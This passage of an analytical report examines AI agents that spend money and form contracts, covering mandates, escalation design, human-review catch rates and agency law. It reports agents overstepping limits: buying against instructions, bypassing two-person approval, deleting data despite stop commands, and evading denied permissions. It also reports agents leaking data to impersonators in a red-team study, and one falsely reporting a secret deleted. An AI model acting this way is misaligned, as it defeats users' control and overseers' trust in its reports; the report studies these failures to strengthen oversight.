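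Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. This can happen when the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier.

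AP2 should block a clothing purchase if the user never signed a mandate to buy clothes. If the user signed one last month and it is still valid, the agent might use it, because AP2 lets the agent choose which mandate to use. The purchase would then look properly authorized.

### What companies allow in late 2026

Companies are still cautious about letting agents pay alone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November, and its agents need the user's approval for every purchase (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). Walmart announced Agent Profiles in October and planned to launch them the following month. Cross reports that customers can use them to set a spending limit or require approval before an agent completes a purchase.

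A retailer's cap covers only purchases from that retailer, so a customer who sets $200 at each of five stores has let an agent spend up to $1,000. A cap on the card limits the total across all five. The payments processor FIS has called for virtual cards for individual agents, with a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an automatic expiry date.

The card networks are working on ways to identify agents and share what their users have authorized. Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Visa and Mastercard are also developing a common "know your agent" framework with the payments company Ant International, PYMNTS reported in September in *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026).

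EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for payments by agents. It would let merchants, card issuers and networks see what a consumer allowed an agent to do. They don't routinely exchange that information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

Some banks have set the limit for outside agents at zero. Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let them read account data but not move customers' money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, says the firm blocks a double-digit number of unauthorized agent logins each week. This limit is reasonable in an open environment, but it doesn't determine what an agent may buy with a card, because those payments don't require it to log in to the bank.

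### Permission to spend and good judgment

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that a payment system can verify permission to spend but not the judgment behind a purchase. In Wagman's example, a user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family vacation. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorized and every company delivers what the agent ordered, but the family doesn't get the trip it wanted.

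The simplest remedy is to have a person approve each purchase. Wagman thinks this won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that always asks is only a faster checkout button. The argument is good for small purchases such as cables, but weaker for a $5,000 vacation. There the agent still does most of the work by finding the flights and hotels, and the user can check the dates in a minute.

#### Tighter mandates

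Wagman proposes mandates that include priorities, acceptable trade-offs and reasons to escalate, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so it could support one on nonrefundable purchases. But every seller's software would have to recognize the new limit, because it must refuse any order containing a limit it doesn't recognize. Sellers would also have to describe their refund terms in a form that software can check, whereas AP2's sample order gives the return policy only as the phrase "30-day returns".

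The seller's software can check a limit on the distance to the beach just as easily, if the user thinks to set one, but it can't verify that a hotel is one "the children will like". The more exactly users specify what they want, the more of the shopping they have done themselves. Tighter mandates therefore work best for purchases that a company makes repeatedly, such as servers, because it can write the specification once and reuse it.

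#### Refunds

A right to return goods gives a person time to notice a mistake, much like a clearance period. EU consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates. Businesses don't have it, so a company buying servers has to negotiate its own return terms.

Easy refunds also shift costs to sellers. If returns are free, a buyer's agent can order servers from three sellers and keep the best delivery, while the other two sellers pay for shipping and can't sell their servers until they are returned. A return fee discourages this and still limits the buyer's loss.

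#### Liability rules

No rule clearly determines who pays for an authorized purchase that the user didn't want. Wagman's candidates include the user, if the instruction was vague, and the company behind the agent, if its model misunderstood. The loss could also fall on a merchant whose agent bargained too hard, the platform that ranked the offers, or the payment company. One possible rule would assign the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade.

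Better records could leave buyers worse off until such a rule exists. According to Cross, card rules written for human buyers currently make merchants bear the loss by default when a customer disputes an agent's purchase. A seller with a signed mandate has a stronger defense. If a record proves that the officer allowed $18,000 for servers, the buyer would find it harder to return a poor choice that cost $17,000.

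Wagman doubts that the industry will solve this by itself, because each company writing the standards would prefer that another company bear the loss. Lawmakers have so far focused on related problems. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Fortune points out that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking different companies' records. Another bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, concerns hacking damage.

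Two companies with a supply contract can agree on who pays for an agent's mistake without waiting for a law. The buyer could pay the return fee when its agent misreads a correct description, and the seller could take the servers back for free when its agent described them wrongly. Both would have to keep their agents' messages, because a mandate alone doesn't show which agent made the mistake.

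## Escalation policies and what human reviewers catch

When an agent reaches the threshold at which it must ask a person, the escalation policy determines who that person is, what they see, how long they have, and what the agent does if they never answer. If the policy is poorly designed, bad requests can get through even when the threshold is well calculated, because a reviewer with too many requests and too little information may approve the bad ones along with the good.

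### The parts of an escalation policy

The hospital and the buyer might write policies like these:

| Part | Scan request | Server order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two notes disagree on how many therapy sessions the patient attended | The best offer is nonrefundable |
| Recipient | The authorization nurse on duty, then the on-call physician | The purchasing officer, then a deputy |
| Information | Both notes, the insurer's rule, and what the agent has already told the insurer | The seller's terms, the next-best offer, and any holds the agent has placed |
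| Deadline | Wednesday at 10 a.m., two hours before the scanner slot lapses | Thursday at 5 p.m., a day before the hold on the servers lapses |
| If nobody answers | Ask for one more day | Let the hold lapse and reserve servers from a seller that accepts returns |

A good escalation trigger doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own mistake. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they interrupt their coding agents. The most common reason (65%) was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An agent that has misunderstood its task may be fully confident, in which case a confidence threshold won't stop it. Separate software can more easily detect two records that conflict, or an order that departs from an agreed plan.

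The organization should choose the escalation trigger, because employees differ widely in how much autonomy they give agents. In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. If each purchasing officer set their own limit, it might depend more on who was on duty than on what the agent was buying.

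Escalations should go to a role with a deputy, because a named nurse may be on vacation. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules attached to roles in teams of coding agents. Each rule specified a trigger, the responsible roles, the evidence they needed and the consequences. When new agents took over, their work was correct 25.4% of the time without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Although those agents were writing software together rather than escalating to people, the result is a reason for the hospital to build its policy into the software around the agent as well as describe it in the prompt.

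Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that inadequate human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them the agent's actions went through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a nurse who sees only "Submit MRI request?" can't tell what the request contains.

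### When nobody answers

Suppose the nurse hasn't answered by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. If the agent stops, it sends nothing false, but the slot lapses at noon and the patient has to wait for another. If it proceeds, it may keep the slot, but the insurer could receive an untrue statement in the physician's name. The agent could also take a reversible interim step, such as asking the insurer's agent and the scanner desk to extend their holds by a day.

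Interim steps also cost money. Suppose the extension costs the hospital $20 and the nurse has an 80% chance of answering during the extra day. If the nurse doesn't answer, the agent sends the draft anyway. Suppose also that a review costs $12 and catches every mistake, and that a wrong request costs $480. The extension is then cheaper than sending the draft now only if the draft has at least an 8% chance of being wrong.

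Stopping is usually acceptable for the servers. The buyer may lose a good price when the hold expires, but an agent that accepts a nonrefundable offer without approval could lose the full price of the order. An urgent scan should go straight to the on-call physician instead of waiting for the nurse's deadline.

An interim step often needs the counterparty's consent, so the two organizations should agree on it beforehand. Their contract could let either agent extend a hold once, for one day. Without such a limit, the agents could keep renewing the hold while each organization assumes the other is handling the case.

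### One person and several agents

A purchasing officer may have several agents waiting for answers at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, published in October 2026, models this situation. Each agent has one task and lacks one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for the servers. The date may be in the company's records. In each period the agent can search the records, do other work on the task, or wait, and it can also ask the officer a question. The officer is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each.

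The model assumes that the agent knows its chances of finding the date, that every answer is correct and that the agent never acts on a guess. Each search, notification to the officer, answer and period of delay has a cost.

#### When to search again and when to ask

For an agent with no other work, one threshold sets how many searches may fail before it asks, and a second sets when it should stop searching while it waits for an answer. Both depend on the probability that the next search succeeds, which falls with each failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the date is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After five failures, the next search has about a 2% chance, because the date probably isn't there.

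While the question waits, another search is worthwhile if

q × (h + w / a) > s

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, s is its cost, h is the cost of the officer's answer, w is the cost of a period's delay, and a is the chance that the officer is available in a given period. The officer takes 1 / a periods to answer on average, so the part in parentheses is what a successful search saves.

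In the paper's example, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the officer is available half the time. A successful search saves 3, so the agent should keep searching while its chance of success is above 3.3%. It therefore stops after five failures.

If the agent's search succeeds before it asks, it also avoids the cost of interrupting the officer. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if the cost is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At a cost of 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would afterward, because sending the question makes the interruption unavoidable.

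The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of its quality. An agent that can compare prices while it waits for an answer should sometimes ask sooner than one with nothing else to do. In one of the paper's examples, the officer has to answer 75% of the time when the agent has such work and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Letting agents withdraw a question after they find the answer themselves makes asking early less wasteful, so it can also increase the officer's workload even though it lowers the total cost.

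#### Which question to answer first

If no search can succeed anymore and the agents have no other work, the officer should start with the question whose delay causes the largest loss per period. Suppose delay causes a loss of 4 per period for one order and 1 for another, and the officer is available half the time. The order handled second waits two extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 2 if the officer handles the more urgent order first and 8 otherwise.

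When agents' searches can still succeed, the best sequence for answering their questions depends on the whole queue. In the paper's example, order A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Order B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two orders, the officer should answer A first. But if there is also an order C, the least urgent, which only the officer can resolve, the officer should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and free the officer for C. The paper proves that no score calculated for each question separately gives the best sequence in every queue.

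Its own method counts the delay each question causes the other agents against asking it, estimating that delay pair by pair. In 864 simulated queues of three or four tasks, the method cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average, and 18–31% less than simple rules such as always asking. The paper also tested it on language-model agents choosing suppliers. When searches were expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the method saved 11% on average compared with one that ignored the queue, though the savings varied widely over ten trials. It saved nothing when searches were equally expensive but the person was always available.

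Some companies instead change what triggers an escalation. The paper mentions OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staff are scarce. Escalating fewer cases shortens the queue, but it also lets more errors through unreviewed on the busiest days.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The model's least realistic assumption is that the reviewer always answers correctly. Reviewers can miss errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept software's recommendations without enough checking, and fatigue from repeated approval requests makes this worse.

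#### Clinical alerts

Hospitals have studied a related problem for decades. When a physician prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the physician can usually override it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of warnings about drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of many kinds of warning and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

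An override may be justified if the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or if the physician plans to monitor the patient. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Because this range is so wide, a hospital can't infer from its override rate how many real dangers its physicians miss. There is also little direct evidence on patients, since only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers also track response times, reasons for overrides, and patient outcomes.

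#### Permission requests from coding agents

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many people notice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. In each session, one permission request was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

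Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an employee protecting a company's database might do better. But many real errors are less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked.

In the earlier example, where a review costs $12 and an error costs $480, the hospital's threshold would fall from 97.5% to about 82% if reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, and to 50% if they caught 5%. It would fall only because a review that misses most errors is worth so little.

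In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That could be reasonable, since most commands are probably safe, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, rather than from growing trust.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a habit in 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to reduce their comments most. The approval rate for human-written code didn't rise over the same period. The study didn't measure code quality, so some of the change may be a sensible response to better agents.

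Reviewing code carefully and knowing about risks don't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems.

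#### People and software together

Adding a person to good software can lower accuracy. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy on decisions, and to help when people alone did better than the AI.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that human review can add little when the software is better than the reviewers at catching dangerous commands. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode let through and performed equally well, the catch rate would have risen from 89% to just under 90%. A reviewer is more useful with information that the software lacks, such as what the patient said in a phone call.

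### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to check claims. The system had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. A lawsuit that followed in July alleged that denials took an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). The suit also alleged that one medical director had rejected 60,000 claims in a month; at that speed, 60,000 denials would take 20 hours.

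Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple way to speed up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments. It said the process was "not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The case is relevant to agents even if that is true, because a doctor can sign a batch of denials without reading them, whatever software prepared the batch.

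In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the lawsuit proceed, including claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty. The judge pointed to Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that the judge also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists a joint stipulation on August 12, 2026 and an order of dismissal the next day, so the case may have ended by agreement.

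Patients can rarely prove how an insurer reached a decision, but the insurer can log how long each reviewer has a file open. A manager can then spot a 1.2-second review without waiting for a lawsuit.

### How failures change as agents do more alone

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. In 453 of the incidents a person took part at each step. In the other 242 the agent took the lead, while people delegated, approved or watched. All 12 kinds occurred in both groups, but they took different forms:

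| Failure | A person takes part at each step | The agent takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds the request | Asked for a more professional headshot, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin (170 incidents) | Asked to find cheap eggs, an agent bought a dozen (91) |
| Nobody has time to intervene | A phone alert announced the winner of a darts final before the match (6) | A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds (54) |
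| An attempt to stop the agent fails | A chatbot kept making sexual advances after users rejected them (25) | An agent deleted over 200 emails while its user told it to stop (17) |
| Nobody can repair the damage | A false claim about a journalist came back three days after its removal (22) | An agent took someone off a waitlist and couldn't restore their place (20) |

The counts include only incidents that became public, so they don't show how common each failure is, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between them. The examples are more informative. When a person takes part at each step, the failure is often a bad output that someone can still reject or correct, but when the agent leads, it is more often an action that has already taken effect, sometimes on an outsider. The person on the waitlist, for example, had no connection to the agent or its user, much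 like a patient whose scan two agents are discussing.

Requiring approval doesn't prevent all of these failures, because the approval step can fail too. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A buyer's agent should therefore have its own account, without the purchasing officer's right to approve orders. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration, and the export didn't require human approval.

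A person on the loop also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The user who lost the emails sent repeated stop commands from a phone, then had to reach a computer and end the program directly. For the server order, the officer could have a button that suspends the agent's permission to place orders, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

### Does approval mostly assign blame?

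These results support a cynical view of human approval. If reviewers miss six dangerous commands out of seven, the approval step adds little safety but does provide someone to blame. After a bad server order, the buyer can blame the officer who clicked "approve", and the company that built the agent can say that a human made the decision. The officer may have had fifty requests that day and no practical way to check them. Wang and colleagues argue that whoever configured the system shares responsibility, because the configuration determines what the reviewer can see, stop or undo.

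This criticism applies more to long streams of poorly explained requests than to human review in general. People object more under better conditions, although most of the evidence comes from coding and prescribing, not from dealings between two organizations' agents.

#### Fewer cases

Users reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They probably reject some plans because they changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong, but the 39% rate shows that they don't approve plans automatically. A purchasing officer could likewise approve a shortlist of sellers and terms once, instead of approving every message in the negotiation.

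Targeted warnings also seem to get more attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about common painkillers that appeared only for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%, compared with roughly 20% for drug-combination warnings in general. Acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. When the patient had taken one of these painkillers before, clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings.

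*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button reduces interruptions by quietly widening what the agent may do. It found that, among ways to reduce approval requests, only screening by risk promised both few interruptions and high security, and that no product used it yet. Anthropic's auto mode now does something similar. It returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

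#### Independent information

Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes in their agents' code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without careful review, including destructive commands and access to passwords. The survey can't show that inspecting the changes made them more careful, but reviewers plausibly do better when they have something concrete to check.

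For the scan, the nurse could look up the dates in the physical therapist's system before reading the agent's draft. If the agent has misread the record, its summary will repeat the mistake, and a nurse who sees only the summary can't find it.

#### Enough time

The testers' decline from 17% to 5% over a session is a reason to give reviewers short sessions and breaks, though Anthropic didn't test whether breaks restore attention. A longer deadline alone may not help. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited longer in a queue, and the number of comments fell. The hospital should therefore reserve time for the nurse to read each file, not just extend the deadline.

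#### Real power to refuse

A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to stop it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital where pharmacists could object to a prescription but physicians could reject the objection. The hospital stopped the problem in 137 of the 160 cases where physicians accepted the objection, and in 2 of the 60 where they rejected it. As expected, a rejected objection usually left the prescription unchanged, which shows how much an advisory review depends on the person it is meant to check. If pharmacists had a veto, however, they might wrongly block some prescriptions.

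One user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* denied several permission requests, but the agent found another way to continue. If the nurse refuses to let the agent send the visit notes because they mention a psychiatric diagnosis, the agent might send a summary that mentions it too. The refusal should therefore apply to the purpose as well as the single action, and the agent should stop working on that part of the request until the nurse says what it may send.

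## When an agent's agreement binds its organization

If the buyer's agent accepts a bad offer and no reviewer stops it, the buyer may still have to pay. In most of the United States, two programs can form a contract that no person has read, and the law usually treats a program's acceptance as the act of the organization that uses it.

### How two programs form a contract

The US rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template for state laws written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. An electronic agent is a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without human review. In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts, and a supplier's computer confirms the order because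 it falls within preset parameters. The intention that a contract requires comes from how people programmed and used the machines. The drafters also foresaw software that learns and acts autonomously, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition to include it.

The Act applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from the circumstances. Under the Act, a contract can be valid even though no human took part, but ordinary contract law still determines its terms. A message counts as received once it reaches the system the company uses for such messages, even if no one reads it.

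In 2024 the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar template for countries, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. According to the commission's guide, the law covers systems with unpredictable output, which include language models (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it.

The same article covers actions under an existing contract, such as an automated system's rejection of an insurance claim. But the Model Law doesn't override laws that restrict automation, such as a rule that a clinician must decide denials. A contract can also require human involvement, and an agent's action without it may then have no legal effect. Two companies can use such a term to make an approval threshold legally binding, for example by agreeing that orders above $10,000 take effect only when a purchasing officer signs.

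### Where these rules apply

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted the US Act. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, uses the Act's wording for contracts between two electronic agents. The exception is New York, whose own law on electronic signatures neither provides for nor prohibits electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a court there might turn to the federal E-SIGN Act, which protects contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

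The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries in December 2024. By the time it was adopted, more than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, and a 2005 convention that expressly recognizes automated contracting was in force in 18 countries.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect new legislation to take time, so *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* provides draft terms that companies can put in their contracts in the meantime. The European Law Institute is developing the terms with UNCITRAL and had not approved the draft as of May 2026.

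### Who answers for the agent's actions

The US Act treats an electronic agent as a tool, so an order that a company's computer sends counts as the company's own. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. Without one, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to take it, even if the result was unexpected.

When a buyer rents its agent from a vendor, it can be unclear which of them the agent's agreement binds. UNCITRAL suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These factors will usually point to the buyer, who may still have a claim against the vendor. But Proskauer notes that makers of early agentic devices disclaimed responsibility in their terms and asked users to cover claims against the makers. It also notes that a developer could program an agent to favor a particular seller,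 which would not reflect the user's intention.

### Ability, permission and appearance

An agent may be technically able to do something that its principal has not allowed, and the counterparty may reasonably believe that the principal has allowed it. Here is how the three can differ:

| | Scan request | Server order |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Submit requests in any physician's name | Place orders up to $20,000 |
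| What its principal allows | Only requests that the physician has signed | Orders up to $10,000 |
| What the counterparty can reasonably believe | The physician signed, because the hospital promised to send only signed requests | The limit is $20,000, because the buyer confirmed that figure last week |

Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a company is often bound by a human employee who exceeds their authority, if the other party reasonably believed the employee had it. For example, a company that lets an employee act as its purchasing officer generally has to honor an ordinary order, even if the order exceeded a limit the supplier didn't know about. The supplier's belief has to rest on something the company did, such as giving the employee that job or honoring earlier orders, and not just on the employee's assurances.

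This doctrine may not apply to software, because the US Act calls an electronic agent a tool. The Model Law leaves existing agency law in place and offers countries an optional rule, article 8, that also depends on what each side could expect. Under this rule, the counterparty can't rely on an agent's action if the agent's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. For example, if the buyer's agent orders 1,200 servers from a seller that has never sold the buyer more than twelve, the seller should probably suspect an error.

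A buyer can reduce these disputes by telling sellers what its agent may do. Revealing the agent's exact spending limit would weaken the buyer's bargaining position, but the buyer could announce that any order above a round figure, such as $10,000, needs a signature.

### A limit that changes during the negotiation

In Reid and colleagues' server example, the agent checks its limit only at the start, so it misses the manager's correction from $20,000 to $10,000. Suppose it accepts a price of $16,000 two days later.

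The seller probably has a valid contract. The agent's acceptance counts as the buyer's act, and the seller had no indication that the limit had changed. Article 8 is unlikely to help the buyer, who could have expected an agent that reads its limit once to keep using the old limit. The buyer would have a better case if the manager had told the seller about the correction.

#### Correcting the error

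The US Act gives only narrow rights to undo errors. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can undo an error the other would have caught by following the procedure. This would help a buyer whose order for 100 parts reached the seller as an order for 1,000. The rule covers errors in transmission, so it would not undo the $16,000 acceptance, which arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

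Another rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's electronic agent. They can cancel the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, provided that they report it promptly, return what they received and haven't benefited from what they received. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws limited this right to human errors, so a buyer loses the protection when it replaces a purchasing officer with an agent. The parties' contract and the general law of mistake then govern the agent's errors.

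The contract could release the buyer from the order. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer a term under which a company isn't bound by an "unexpected outcome" if it gives prompt notice. Their draft has three definitions of that phrase, and whether the buyer has to pay could depend on which one the contract uses. If the phrase means an action outside limits written into the contract, and the contract allows orders up to $20,000, the buyer has to pay. If it means a departure from what the user set in its own system, the buyer might not have to pay, because the manager had already set a $10,000 limit. That would be hard on a seller who couldn't see the setting. The third definition depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, which they might still dispute.

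#### Checks that would have stopped it

The most direct remedy is to check the limit again when the agent commits. Reid and colleagues recommend a new check at every privileged action, especially after a delay. Software outside the model would look up the limit, now $10,000, and block the acceptance. If the agent makes an offer instead of accepting one, this check can come too early. A $16,000 offer passes on Tuesday, while the limit is still $20,000, and the seller can accept it on Friday, after the limit has dropped. Lowering the limit should therefore also trigger the withdrawal of any open offer above it.

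Short-lived credentials would also have stopped the purchase. A credential is the digital key that lets the agent place orders, and it can carry the spending limit. If it expired after an hour, the agent would have needed a new one with the $10,000 limit long before it closed the deal, whereas a credential that lasted a week would have let the purchase through. However, when credentials are short-lived, an outage in the access system can also stop orders the buyer wants.

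Structured statements of terms from both agents would not have stopped the purchase, because both would have listed the same servers at $16,000. The buyer's software would also have had to compare the price with the current limit, or the manager would have had to read the statement. Such statements are more useful for catching a wrong quantity or a term that the two companies interpret differently. An automatic receipt is even less useful, because under the US Act it proves that a message arrived but not that its content is unchanged.

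A 24-hour clearance period would have let the manager cancel without having to prove a mistake, if someone noticed the deal in time. Software could alert the manager to any new deal above the current limit. Of the four checks, only the clearance period also helps if the manager discovers the mistake after the agent has closed the deal.

The buyer can recheck limits and make credentials expire sooner without anyone's consent, so it has little reason not to do both. A clearance period needs the seller's agreement and may leave the buyer with a worse price, so it makes more sense for large orders.

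### Why the model shouldn't check authority

All of these checks depend on software outside the model. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports a two-week study of agents that had to work out for themselves whose instructions to follow. The six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus and had email accounts, chat, files and command-line access. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses, often by posing as outsiders with requests.

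Two of the agents ran commands and transferred files for someone who wasn't their owner. They complied with most requests that didn't look harmful, even those with no clear purpose. After a researcher claimed to be short of time, another agent handed over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. An agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but then disclosed the whole email, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

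In another case, an outsider asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its email program, and its owner had to set up the account again. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

The agents did refuse some requests, such as one for their configuration files. One agent treated a request to meet its owner as suspicious and refused to arrange the meeting, but it revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

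The pattern suggests the agents responded more to how harmful a request looked than to who made it. This is a serious weakness in dealings between organizations, where an improper request can look routine. If the insurer's agent asks for the patient's complete file, the hospital's agent may send it because insurers often ask for records. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, the "confused deputy", in which an agent that lacks permission to do something gets an agent with permission to do it. They note that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

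Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur, not to measure how often. Their agents had far more access than a purchasing agent needs, and most of the outsiders were people rather than other companies' agents. Newer models may also be harder to mislead. Still, an organization can't know in advance which message will mislead its agent, and a single such message can bind the organization to a contract or reveal a patient's records.

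Suppose the seller's agent falsely tells the buyer's agent that the manager has restored the $20,000 limit. A model might treat this as true, but software that reads the limit from the buyer's own access system would still apply the actual limit. The law may also favor the buyer, since a seller can hardly claim that it reasonably relied on a permission its own agent invented. But the buyer would need the messages to prove what the agent said, and the servers may already have shipped.

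The model's judgment is still useful for refusing or escalating requests that pass the software's checks. If an order is within the limit but the seller asks for payment to a new bank account, the agent should be free to stop and ask a person. The agent should not be able to raise its own limit, whatever anyone tells it.

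## What changes when both sides act automatically

When two agents deal with each other, an action goes through without human approval only if both organizations' thresholds allow it. Each organization usually sets its threshold to suit itself, and two thresholds that make sense separately can work badly together.

### How two thresholds combine

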